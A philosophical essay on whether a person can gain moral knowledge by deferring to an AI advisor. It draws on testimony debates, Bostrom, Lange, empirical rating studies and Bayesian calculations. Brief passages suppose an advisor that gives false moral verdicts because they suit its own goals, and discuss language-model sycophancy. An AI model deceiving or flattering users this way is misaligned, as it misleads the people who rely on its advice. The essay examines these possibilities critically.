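Karen Jones's *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999) defends learning moral truths from others, using a story that Wiland (1999) retells in a review. Peter had lived for two years in a cooperative house that had to agree unanimously on new members. Several times, other members rejected a man because they thought he was sexist. Peter was committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognizing it. He could spot flagrant cases, and sometimes saw subtler ones once someone had explained them. At other times he couldn't see why the women in the house called a man sexist, or why what they pointed to was evidence of it. He thought it would be irresponsible simply to trust them, and he decided to leave. Jones thinks he should have believed the women, and that he would have borrowed moral knowledge by doing so.

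Peter even has the kind of evidence a local reductionist asks for. The women sometimes explained their judgement, and he then saw for himself that they were right. That gives him some reason to trust them when he can't see this for himself.

Wiland doubts that Peter would be getting any moral knowledge from the women. If Peter already thinks that treating men and women differently is generally unjustified, he need only learn from them that a candidate does so. That is a nonmoral fact about the man's behavior, and Peter can draw the moral conclusion himself. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, answers that almost all our norms for dealing with one another depend on gender, so Peter couldn't use a principle against treating the sexes differently to identify the sexist men. Jones's reply seems stronger. Peter could hear what a candidate had done and still not see that it was sexist, so another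 fact of the same kind wouldn't have helped him.

They also disagree about action. Wiland says that Peter could have believed the women and left anyway, because he preferred a house that decided by majority vote. He concludes that moral trust is better understood as taking advice about what to do than as accepting testimony about what is true. Jones replies that, in the case she intended, Peter left because he wanted no part in unjust decisions, and would have stayed if he had believed the women. She treats advice as a kind of testimony about what a particular person should do here and now. An adviser therefore usually has to know a great deal about that person's other values, so people mostly get advice from intimates, though they can get testimony from strangers.

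An AI with a detailed model of Fred's mind would know him better than anyone close to him does, so it could give him advice as well as testimony. In an extrapolation, testimony interferes less than advice does. If the AI tells the idealized Fred that eating cows is wrong, he still has to weigh that against everything else he cares about. If it tells him that he should give up beef, all things considered, it has done the weighing for him.

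Peter's case also bears on the idealized Fred in a way that McGrath's examples of ordinary deference don't, because even a thorough extrapolation might not remove Peter's handicap. He is bad at recognizing what matters, and he could remain so however many facts he learned. A year's thought might correct this or might only make him surer of his mistakes. If Fred is as bad at judging the treatment of animals as Peter is at judging sexism, telling him to work it out for himself may leave him permanently wrong.

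### If moral claims express attitudes

Everything so far assumes that "eating cows is wrong" states something that a person could know. Expressivists deny this, at least in the ordinary sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* defines the view as the claim that ethical statements express mental states other than beliefs about the world, and that these states make up the statements' meaning. On emotivism, the simplest version, calling an act wrong expresses something like disapproval of it. When the advisor says that eating cows is wrong, Fred then learns at most that the advisor disapproves. He can learn this as easily as he can learn that his wife dislikes olives, but he has no more reason to share the advisor's disapproval than to share her dislike.

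Sliwa grants that emotivists can thus easily explain why moral testimony seems odd, but she thinks their view is implausible because it can't account for moral disagreement. If Fred says that eating cows is wrong and his neighbor says it isn't, they seem to contradict each other, whereas two people with different feelings about olives don't. She thinks defenders of more plausible theories in this family, such as Allan Gibbard's norm-expressivism, would find a special problem with moral testimony as puzzling as moral realists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* roughly describes norm-expressivism as the view that a moral judgement consists in accepting norms for conduct and emotion, perhaps together with a judgement that the act in question fits them.

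On a theory like this, an advisor who tells Fred that eating cows is wrong is in effect asking him to accept a norm against it. Fred might have a reason to do so if he already accepts norms about whose judgement to follow. Suppose he accepts that, on questions of how to live, one should go along with someone who is better informed, calmer and less biased than oneself, and he thinks the advisor fits this description. Then the advisor has a kind of normative authority over him because of his own norms. It would have no such authority if he didn't see it this way, however confident it sounded.

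This makes telling possible, but it also removes a compromise that many philosophers rely on. In Wodak's example, Wei, whom you know to be highly reliable, tells you that someone did something wrong, and you disapprove of the act as a result. According to Wodak, both sides in the debate about moral testimony typically accept that you shouldn't approve or disapprove on this basis, even if you may believe what Wei says. You can hold this position if you think believing an act wrong is separate from disapproving of it. For an emotivist they are the same thing, so either Wei's word can give you a reason to disapprove or it can't give you a reason to think the act wrong. If it can give you a reason to disapprove, then an AI that persuades the idealized Fred by its say-so has directly changed his attitudes, not just a belief he may or may not act on.

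### Whether an AI can testify

On most accounts, a speaker testifies only if she intends to communicate something. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on AI as a source of knowledge, presumes that present-day systems lack such intentions and so can't literally testify. Bell reports that some philosophers have responded by adjusting the concepts: Ori Freiman coined the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony, and Rico Hauswald revised the notion of an epistemic authority to include machines. Bell would rather keep the old concepts and model an AI as if it were a human testifier when that helps answer a question. If some AI turned out to have the right mental states, it could count as a testifier without any modelling.

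Whatever we call the output, Fred needs some entitlement to believe it. A reductionist can let him learn from an AI much as he learns from a thermometer: he sees a reading, has evidence that such readings are usually right, and concludes that this one is too. Non-reductionists have a harder time. Reid's case for trusting people by default rested partly on their natural disposition to tell the truth, which is no reason to trust a machine by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes another view, on which a speaker justifies her hearer's belief by giving an assurance, and he may complain to her if the claim is false. It is unclear what such a complaint to a language model would amount to. So Fred may need evidence to trust an AI even if he needs none to trust his wife.

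### Fred's sum

Suppose Fred knows all the relevant facts about cows and gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that eating them is wrong. He also knows that, on questions like this, the advisor says "wrong" in 95% of the cases where the act is wrong and in 5% of the cases where it isn't. The advisor then tells him that eating cows is wrong.

Imagine 1,000 such questions, in 300 of which the act is wrong. The advisor says "wrong" in 285 of those 300, and also in 35 of the other 700. It therefore says "wrong" 320 times and is right in 285 of them:

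0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) ≈ 0.89

Fred should raise his credence that the act is wrong from 0.3 to about 0.89. If the advisor had said "not wrong", he should have lowered it to about 0.02. The arithmetic would be the same for a question about trains, as one would expect if the No Difference Thesis is true. But 0.89 is not enough for knowledge by most people's standards, since about one in nine of these "wrong" verdicts is mistaken.

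Fred ends below 0.95 because he weighs the verdict together with his earlier doubts. Bell describes a rival view, pre-emption, on which a person should replace his own considerations with the expert's judgement. Fred would then ignore his 0.3, and if he had no other view to start from, he would end at 0.95. Pre-emption is attractive if the advisor has already taken account of everything behind Fred's doubts. But the 95% figure alone doesn't justify pre-emption, because it measures how often the advisor condemns wrong acts, and Fred needs to know how often the acts the advisor condemns are wrong.

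How often the advisor condemns innocent acts matters as much as how often it condemns wrong ones. An advisor that condemns 95% of wrong acts and half of innocent ones would raise Fred's confidence that the act is wrong only from 0.3 to about 0.45. Bell mentions the sycophancy of language models, their tendency to agree with the user. If an advisor repeats whatever Fred seems inclined to think, it is as likely to say "wrong" when the act is innocent as when it isn't, and Fred should stay at 0.3.

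Fred must also avoid counting the same opinion twice. If he reached 0.3 after reading the advisor's case against beef, the advisor's verdict should move him less than if he had reached 0.3 without reading it. The rates also have to hold for questions as hard as this one. An advisor could have an excellent average on questions about torture and theft and still do badly on questions about eating beef.

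Most importantly, the calculation makes sense only if there is a moral truth for the advisor to be right about. A moral realist can take the 95% literally. On a response-dependent view, the advisor can track the truth only if the idealized Fred's conclusion doesn't depend on the advisor's verdict. An emotivist can't give the rates their ordinary meaning, because on his view there are no cases in which it is simply true that the act is wrong. He could reinterpret them, for example as how often the advisor disapproves of things that Fred would disapprove of on reflection, but then the 0.89 is a prediction about what Fred would disapprove of.

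Even if there is a moral truth to track, Fred has to know how often the advisor judges right and wrong acts correctly. He could check a weather forecaster by comparing a few hundred forecasts with the weather. But to find out that the advisor correctly identifies 95% of wrong acts, he would need a list of acts he already knows to be wrong, and that list wouldn't cover his question about cows.

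## How to tell that an advisor is right about morality

Fred's lack of a list of wrong acts is an instance of what philosophers call the credentials problem. If he knew which acts were wrong, he wouldn't need the advisor, and because he doesn't know, he can't check its answers. The problem is how to recognize moral experts, so it would remain even if there were many of them. People who rely on weather forecasts don't have this problem, because they can see whether a forecast was right without knowing any meteorology.

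The dilemma is a little too simple because it divides people into moral experts and everyone else. Fred may be a good judge of promises and a poor judge of how to treat animals. He can then check the advisor's answers about promises, but it is doubtful how much he can infer from them about its judgment on animals. Fileva thinks that although moral expertise has no formal credentials, in ordinary life we need only people whom we can justifiably see as more reliable than ourselves, and most of us know some, at least in particular areas of morality. That seems right about an aunt whose dealings with people Fred has watched for thirty years, but he has no comparable evidence about a new AI.

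Fred could also look at how people fare after taking the advisor's advice. If they quarrel less and regret less, that is evidence that the advice is good, and he can gather it without being a moral expert. This test works best for advice about the advisee's own life. If Fred gives up beef, cows get most of the benefit, and he started out not knowing whether that benefit outweighs his loss. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral experts must know moral theory and couldn't counsel other people without it. Fred might therefore ask what theory lies behind the advisor's verdicts, but then he has to judge the theory.

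The same difficulty affects Fred's trust in himself. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, McGrath's argument about moral disagreement rests on two assumptions. The first is that we should give the opinions of our epistemic peers, the people we have reason to think are as smart and informed about a subject as we are, the same weight as our own. The second is that we should treat everybody as a peer about morality, because we have no independent way to identify the people who are better at it. On these assumptions, Fred can't dismiss the advisor merely because nobody has certified it, since nobody has certified him either. Sherman (2014) challenges this argument in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* and thinks the situation is less bad than McGrath claims.

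### A puzzle for moral realists

If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, one would expect some people to be better than others at finding them, as some people are better at geography. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath asks why deferring about morality should then seem any odder than deferring about geography. A reply to her, *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, lays out the argument like this:

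1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Moral deference does seem suspicious.
4. So moral realism is false.

Emotivists and relativists can explain the suspicion easily, because they think there is no independent fact for an expert to report. McGrath calls the puzzle formidable but doesn't claim to have refuted realism. The response she finds most promising is that in morality we want to understand why an act is right as well as know that it is.

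The credentials problem suggests rejecting the second premise instead. There may be moral experts whom we can't identify, and it is reasonable to be wary of deferring to someone who may not be one. This probably explains only part of the suspicion of moral deference. The husband who gives up meat on his wife's word still seems odd even if she is reliably right about such things and he knows it.

Controversy explains some of people's wariness about deference, but not all of it. The reply to McGrath tests this with Dave, who takes Dana's word that torturing babies is wrong, that capital punishment deters crime, or that God exists. His deference seems more suspicious in the last two cases, but it is suspicious in the first as well, even though hardly anyone disputes that torturing babies is wrong.

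*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers the puzzle by arguing that the cases behind it don't involve experts. In a pure case the two people know the same non-moral facts, and neither is more biased, tired or drunk than the other. They nearly fit the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of epistemic peers, who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments and equally intelligent, thoughtful and unbiased. It is unreasonable on any subject to discard your own reasoning in favor of a peer's. Even philosophers who think peers should give ground when they disagree recommend meeting in the middle or suspending judgement, not simply adopting the other person's view.

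This solution assumes that two people who know the same non-moral facts have the same moral evidence. A realist might object that some people notice moral facts that others miss, as the women in Peter's house seem to have done. According to the reply, McGrath's critic of realism can't appeal to such facts without conceding that they exist. So the solution may rescue realism from the puzzle, but it doesn't show that there are no moral experts or that deferring to one is never fine.

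A superintelligent advisor would think better than Fred does, so it would not be his peer. On McGrath's full definition, his deference to it would therefore hardly ever be pure, and the peer explanation gives him no reason to be suspicious. This leaves open whether an advisor that is better at thinking is also better at morality.

### Bostrom's principle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "principle of epistemic deference". He argues that a superintelligence would be better placed than we are to find things out, so its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics, and we should defer to its opinion whenever that is feasible. Bostrom applies this to the choice of an AI's goals. Our own best theory of what is valuable might be badly wrong, so it would be safer to describe the goal indirectly and let the AI work out the details. He discusses coherent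 extrapolated volition (CEV) as one such description, and the simpler idea of telling the AI to do whatever is morally right as another.

A superintelligence that is better than we are at judging facts would plausibly be better at judging morality too. People often go wrong about morality because they are ignorant, hasty, inconsistent or self-interested, and a superintelligence might be less so. For example, it might notice that Fred's reasons for condemning a neighbor who kicks his dog apply equally to the slaughterhouse that supplies Fred's beef.

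But suppose Fred and his wife agree about all the facts and see all the implications, and still differ because she gives animal pain more weight than he does. It is less obvious how a more intelligent advisor would help. If moral facts consist in what an idealized Fred would conclude, the advisor's intelligence helps fairly directly, because working out what somebody would conclude is a matter of psychology and the advisor is good at psychology. If moral realism is true, it helps only if people can discover the right weight for animal pain by thinking better. A realist may well believe that, but realism alone doesn't imply it. If emotivism is true, there is no right weight to discover.

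*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on arguably the two most famous dilemmas in ethics became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total good and less to individual rights. A utilitarian might call this progress, but the article raises two other possible explanations. Logically smarter models may be more susceptible to moral arithmetic only because respect for rights is harder to put into operation, or the developers may have brought in their own ethical judgements. The change in the answers is compatible with all three explanations, so it doesn't settle whether the newer version gives better moral advice.

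Bostrom's principle also concerns what a superintelligence believes, but Fred hears only what it tells him. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so an advisor might know that eating cows is wrong and tell Fred it's fine because that suits its goals. Fred therefore has to check the advisor's honesty as well as its judgement, and greater intelligence makes its honesty harder to check.

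### Replacing Fred's reasons or adding to them

If Fred somehow established that the advisor was a better judge, he would still have to decide what to do with his own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers this question for expert fields such as medicine and finance. He starts from Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. The authority must be in a much better position than the person to know about the subject, and the person must correctly believe that it can and will help. By this definition, even a morally brilliant AI is not an authority for Fred until he recognizes it as one, so he still faces the credentials problem.

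Lange uses the term *AI preemptionism* for pre-emption applied to AI, where the output replaces the user's own reasons. The main argument for it is based on track records. If the advisor is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and Fred about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 410 of 1,000 questions, and the advisor will be right on 380 of those. Fred will be right 950 times if he always sides with the advisor, but only about 775 times if he sides with himself in half of their disagreements, chosen at random.

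Lange thinks preemption is still a mistake, and that AI strengthens the standard objections to it. Authorities sometimes overlook a consideration that a layperson knows about, and a user impressed by an AI's statistics may assume it has already considered everything. A person who has learned to trust a corrupt authority may find it hard to stop, and an AI shows fewer of the signs, such as hesitation or visibly bad reasoning, that expose a bad human expert. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left without reasons for her judgment.

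His alternative is a total evidence view, on which the output is one weighty reason among the user's others. In practice he asks users to defer to a recognized authority by default, but to withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations, which apply to Fred as follows:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI. Hospitals can validate software that reads scans by following up the patients. Nobody has done anything similar for verdicts about cows.
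- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. Fred might find that the advisor always favors whatever most people in his country already do.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- Fred has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange's rule is closer to preemption than the phrase "total evidence" suggests, because the user simply defers when none of the four situations arises. Weighing every reason properly often gives the same result as deferring. If Fred knows that the advisor condemns 95% of wrong acts and 5% of innocent ones, his own opinion will outweigh its verdict only if he was already more than 95% sure of the opposite. The two approaches give different results for his firmest convictions. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.001 to the claim that gratuitous cruelty is permissible, and the advisor says that it is. Under preemption, his probability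 rises to 0.95. If he weighs the verdict together with his prior opinion, it rises to only about 0.02.

Lange thinks few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities, even in ordinary expert fields. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

### Whom people take for a moral expert

Fred might ask other people whether the advisor is any good. Researchers have asked the public roughly this question, and people think quite highly of AI advice.

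In the comparative Moral Turing Test, which the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000, judges compare a machine's moral answers with a person's, and the machine passes if its answers seem at least as good. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint for drug money, was or wasn't wrong, and picked the best answer for each. GPT-4 answered the same questions in at most 600 characters. The researchers showed the ten pairs to American adults without saying who had written them, and analyzed the replies of 286.

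These adults rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they identified the computer's answer more often than chance would predict, possibly because it seemed better. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a response by other researchers in the journal that published the experiment, attributes the high ratings to style. Either way, the experiment couldn't show much about judgement on hard questions, because few people need an expert to tell them that acts such as armed robbery are wrong.

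In 2025, Danica Dillion, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, and colleagues published a harder comparison, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first of two experiments, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly higher than those by other people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas, half of it from GPT-4o and half from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may account for some of the difference. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be cautious about such results,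 given how difficult the columnist's questions are.

Whether people know the source of moral advice also affects how they judge it. Knowledge at Wharton reports experiments, run in 2023 and 2025, in which 72% of one group said they would not prefer an AI's answer to an ethical question. The share was 53% among people who saw the advice and its source, and 46% among people who saw only the advice.

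People may see an advisor as a moral expert even if it is unreliable. The 900 raters had no answer key for the 50 dilemmas, so when they called a piece of advice morally correct, they were reporting that it agreed with their own views or persuaded them. Their ratings would be just as high if GPT-4o were merely good at telling Americans, in a warm tone, what they already believed. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* similarly cautions that users' perceptions of these systems may not reflect what the systems can do. Fred can treat the ratings as evidence of the advisor's manner, and perhaps of how conventional its advice is. Newer models have replaced all of these, and people would presumably rate them at least as highly, but those ratings wouldn't show that the newer models are reliable either.

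### Checks that Fred could run

Fred can most obviously check the advisor by asking it about cases he is sure of, such as torturing people for fun or returning a lost wallet. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that the advisor is reliable, with the 95% and 5% rates from before, and a 40% chance that its answers are no better than coin tosses. Each right answer is 1.9 times as likely from a reliable advisor as from one that guesses. After five right answers in a row, he should be about 97% confident that the advisor is reliable.

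However, the advisor might be a conformist, which gives the accepted answer where there is one and guesses where there isn't. A conformist does as well on settled cases as a reliable advisor, so if Fred's 40% is for that possibility, no number of right answers on settled cases will reassure him. Conformists are also easy to build. MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program described in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, learned from a professional ethicist who weighed four duties in a range of cases and said which response was right. It found a rule that reproduced all of her judgements and applied it to new cases. At best it can approximate what she would advise, and it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

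A more demanding test is to ask an advisor about moral questions on which most people have since changed their minds. One could build a model only from texts written before 1750, ask it about slavery, and see whether its answer is closer to today's view than to the common view of that time. This would show whether the model does more than repeat common opinion, provided that we are right about slavery and that foresight about slavery is a sign of good judgement about open questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Failure on settled cases is more informative than success, because an advisor that recommends torturing people for fun has something wrong with it, whatever it says about eating meat.

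Alternatively, Fred could test whether the advisor can predict the conclusions Fred will reach later. The advisor writes down what Fred will think about twenty moral questions after a year's reflection, and seals the list so that it can't influence him. If most of the predictions come true, the advisor understands how Fred thinks. On a response-dependent view, this is nearly all the evidence Fred could want, because what he would conclude after enough reflection makes an answer right. If moral realism is true, it shows much less, because the advisor might be predicting Fred's mistakes. For example, the advisor might foresee that Fred will rationalize eating beef because he likes it.

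Older models were not very good at a simpler version of this task. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predicted the average ratings that 940 people would give 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the real ratings but were clearly off for 52 of the 60 situations. A high correlation doesn't rule out such errors, since a model that rated every bad act a point too harshly would still put the acts in the right order. The size of the error matters for Fred, because he might give up beef if eating cows is seriously wrong but not if it is slightly regrettable.

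Fred could also consult several advisors that different companies built. If two advisors with the same 95% and 5% rates make unrelated mistakes and both say that eating cows is wrong, his 0.3 rises to about 0.99, compared with 0.89 after one. But if the second always repeats the first, he should stay at 0.89. Real systems seem to lie somewhere between these extremes. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favored inaction over action in moral dilemmas, and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation was logically identical. Companies train these models on much the same human writing and in similar ways, so the models can easily share a mistake. Fred learns more when they disagree than when they agree, since at least one of them must be wrong if there is a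 single right answer.

A simple consistency test can detect the same bias. Fred can ask "Should I keep eating beef?" and, in a separate conversation, "Should I stop eating beef?" If the advisor answers "no" to both, it has contradicted itself, and he can see this without knowing any moral truths. Passing the test is little evidence that the advisor is right, because its answers can be consistent and still wrong.

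### When Fred is unsure of the advisor

None of these checks will make Fred certain, so his calculation has to allow for an unreliable advisor. Return to the 60% chance that the advisor is reliable and the 40% chance that it says "wrong" half the time whatever the truth. If eating cows is wrong, the chance that it says so is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and if eating cows isn't wrong, the chance that it says "wrong" anyway is

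0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23.

Fred's probability that eating cows is wrong therefore becomes

(0.3 × 0.77) / (0.3 × 0.77 + 0.7 × 0.23) ≈ 0.59.

His confidence that eating cows is wrong rises only to 0.59, compared with 0.89 when he was sure of the advisor.

The verdict also changes what he thinks of the advisor. He thought it fairly unlikely that eating cows was wrong, so a reliable advisor would probably not have said so, and his confidence that the advisor is reliable drops from 60% to about 49%. If the same advisor had instead told him that gratuitous cruelty was permissible, the drop would have been much larger. A reliable advisor would say that about 5% of the time, by Fred's lights, and a coin would say it half the time:

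(0.6 × 0.051) / (0.6 × 0.051 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.13.

| The advisor's verdict | Fred's probability that it is true, before | After, if he is sure the advisor is reliable | After, if he is 60% sure | His trust in the advisor afterwards, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating cows is wrong | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 49% |
| Gratuitous cruelty is permissible | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 13% |

If Fred hears both verdicts, the second cancels most of the effect of the first. His credence that eating cows is wrong ends up at about 0.35, nearly where it began.

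This seems the right way to treat an advisor that approves of cruelty. Someone who could be talked into cruelty by an impressive machine that gave no reasons would be dangerous. The calculation explains why a sensible person can reject the machine's verdict without first refuting it, since his conviction that cruelty is wrong is evidence that the machine has malfunctioned.

But by the same calculation, with the same numbers, a planter in 1750 who was as sure that slavery is permissible as Fred is that cruelty isn't would also keep his belief. If an advisor told him that slavery is wrong, his probability that this is true would rise only from 0.001 to 0.003, and his trust in the advisor would fall to 13%.

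The two men differ in whether they are entitled to the 0.001. The planter profits from slavery and has probably never asked the enslaved people what they think of it. Fred has nothing to gain from condemning cruelty, and almost everyone would agree with him, especially its victims. Bayes' rule takes a person's starting probabilities as given, so it can't show that the planter is unjustified in being so sure. Extrapolation could help, since an idealized planter who knew more and had grown up farther together with other people would presumably hold his opinion less firmly before any advisor spoke to him.

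A long record of success would help less than one might expect. Suppose the planter has become 99.9% confident that the advisor is reliable. When it condemns slavery, his trust falls only to about 99%, but he still assigns a probability of just 0.02 to slavery being wrong. Because the advisor condemns one innocent act in twenty, a mistake by the advisor is much more likely than his being wrong about something he is sure of. If he knew that it condemned only one innocent act in ten thousand, its verdict would raise the probability that slavery is wrong to about 0.91. But to learn that the error rate was so low, he would have to check its answers to tens of thousands of questions whose answers he already knew.

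In practice, a bare verdict can sway Fred on questions where he is undecided, such as beef, but can't overturn his firmest convictions. This limit will sometimes block a moral discovery, but I think it is acceptable for bare verdicts, because an advisor that is right about something shocking can usually give reasons too, and a planter who ignores the verdict may still find the reasons hard to answer.

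In an extrapolation, somebody has to decide how much the idealized Fred initially trusts the advisor. The AI might add "this advisor is right about 95% of moral questions" to the facts he knows. He can then combine this statistic with a record of the advisor's verdicts and work out that eating cows is probably wrong, even though the statistic seems to be only about a machine. Firth and Brandt wanted to keep that kind of conclusion out of the idealized person's information, so anyone who shares their reasons has to withhold the statistic too and let the idealized Fred judge the advisor by checks like the ones above.

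## What a verdict without reasons leaves out

Suppose Fred's checks come out well and he rightly trusts the advisor about beef. The advisor tells him that eating cows is wrong, gives no reasons, and he believes it. On most accounts of testimony, he now has moral knowledge. The next evening a friend grills salmon for him, and he doesn't know whether he may eat it.

Philosophers who think Fred still lacks something usually say that he lacks moral understanding. Hills has developed the most detailed account of it, beginning with a 2009 paper. Her account breaks understanding down into abilities, so we can check which ones Fred has.

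### Six abilities

According to Hills, to understand why a moral claim *p* is true, a person must judge that *p* is true and that *q* is the reason why. For Fred, *p* is that eating cows is wrong, and *q* might be that it makes them suffer for a meal he could easily do without. In the right sort of circumstances, the person must also be able to do six things with *p* and *q*, or with a similar claim *p′* and its reason *q′*. In the right-hand column below, I assume that Fred's deference is pure, meaning that he had all the facts about cows before he asked.

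| Someone who understands can | Fred, who has heard only that eating cows is wrong |
|---|---|
| follow another person's explanation of *p* | probably can, but he could before he asked |
| explain *p* in her own words | can say only that the advisor told him |
| conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true | can't, since he knew about the suffering and remained undecided |
| conclude from *q′* that *p′* is true, or probably true | can't, so learning that salmon suffer doesn't help him at dinner |
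| name *q* as the explanation when she learns *p* | can guess |
| name *q′* as the explanation when she learns *p′* | can guess |

Fred fails before he gets to the table, because he has no *q*. He knows that cows suffer and that eating them is wrong, but he doesn't connect the two.

On this account, nobody can understand why something is wrong unless it is wrong. If eating cows is fine, a man who fluently explains why it is wrong, and extends his explanation consistently to salmon, is mistaken and so doesn't understand. This makes understanding hard to use as a test in an extrapolation. An AI can observe whether the Fred it models explains himself well and treats similar cases alike, but it can't tell whether he understands without already knowing which acts are wrong.

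### Salmon, crickets and digital minds

At dinner, Fred doesn't know which of the many facts about cows makes eating them wrong. Suppose he can think of four possible reasons, each with different implications for wild salmon, crickets, and a digital mind (one that runs as software) that can suffer. In the table, "fine" means only that the reason being considered doesn't count against the case.

| Why eating cows might be wrong | Eating wild salmon | Eating crickets | Making a digital mind suffer for fun |
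|---|---|---|---|
| Cows suffer | Wrong if salmon suffer | Wrong if crickets suffer | Wrong |
| Ranchers clear forests for cattle | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Cows form lasting bonds with each other | Fine | Fine | Depends on whether it has companions |
| Fred ought to respect a tradition that holds cows sacred | Fine | Fine | Fine |

Suppose Fred thinks that exactly one of the four reasons explains why eating cows is wrong, that each is equally likely, and that there is an 80% chance that salmon suffer. If suffering is the only one that could make eating salmon wrong, and nothing else is wrong with it, the chance that he shouldn't eat salmon is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the advisor had told him that suffering is what makes eating cows wrong, the chance would be 0.8. If the advisor had mentioned the forests instead, it would be 0. In all three cases Fred is equally sure that eating cows is wrong.

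Further verdicts would help. If the advisor says that eating wild salmon is also wrong, suffering is the only one of the four candidates left, and Fred has worked out a reason from two bare verdicts. With sixteen candidates, he might need only four verdicts, if each ruled out half of those remaining. Schoolchildren sometimes use the answers at the back of a textbook this way, and the idealized Fred, who thinks quickly and has a year, could presumably learn a good deal from the same method. So a bare verdict can contribute to understanding.

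But Fred has to come up with the candidate rules himself and recognize the bad ones. The verdicts about cows and salmon also fit a rule that suffering matters only in animals with backbones, and a rule that it matters only in animals described before 1900. He would dismiss the rule about 1900 as absurd but might take the one about backbones seriously, using some moral understanding he already had.

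### If Fred can ask about every case

Someone might say that Fred doesn't need to work anything out. If the advisor is always available, Fred can ask about the salmon, and about crickets when somebody offers him some. With a complete list of correct verdicts, he would never have to draw a moral conclusion for himself. Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, reports that Hills regards moral understanding as the only way to do the right thing reliably, but a complete list, if there could be one, would be another way.

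Fred would still need to realize that he had something to ask. He might ask about steak but never think to ask about jelly, which often contains gelatin from cattle, or about a joke he is about to make at a colleague's expense. *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, which Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) wrote as a challenge to pessimists, describes a sailor called Gillian who lands on an island whose inhabitants are at war with each other and with every visitor. She has an e-reader that holds all the moral beliefs of a moral expert, someone whose moral beliefs are significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. It continuously scans all her beliefs and displays the relevant verdict on her glasses, so she doesn't have to ask.

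A device that works only from Gillian's beliefs would repeat her factual mistakes. If Fred wrongly believes that the jelly is made from seaweed, he will get the verdict on seaweed. The idealized Fred makes no such mistakes, so a complete list would help him more than it would help the actual Fred.

A person can also carry out a correct verdict badly. If Fred is told "Comfort your sister", he still has to work out most of how to do it, and he may do it clumsily. The advisor could give more detailed verdicts, down to which sentence to say next. If they were detailed enough, Fred would behave just as a wise and kind man would, but he would be doing it by reading instructions from his glasses.

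How far a perfect advisor removes the need for understanding depends on what understanding is for. With a perfect advisor, Fred doesn't need it to deal with new cases. He doesn't need it to catch the advisor's mistakes either, since there are none, but he can't be sure that his advisor is perfect. Suppose it condemns eating cows because they suffer but permits eating an animal that suffers just as much. Someone who understood the case against beef would become suspicious, whereas Fred, who has only the verdicts, would accept the new one.

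Routley also reports that Hills thinks understanding is essential for justifying ourselves to others. If Fred campaigns to close the slaughterhouse, a farmer may ask him why. Fred can say that the advisor condemns it. If the farmer trusts the advisor, he then has as much basis for the belief as Fred does. If he doesn't, Fred has given him nothing to examine or dispute, even though the farmer will lose his herd if the campaign succeeds. The advisor could write Fred a speech setting out the reasons, but then it would no longer be giving bare verdicts.

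Understanding may have some value apart from its uses. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", as opposed to someone who merely has access to one. A complete list would give Fred access to a compass without making him one, so understanding would still have this value even if he had a perfect advisor. People will disagree about how much it is worth. Virtue in the living Fred is good for him and his neighbors, but it is harder to say why a model of Fred inside a calculation should be virtuous. One answer is that Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Many people would like to understand right and wrong for themselves, and for them the extrapolation should produce someone who does.

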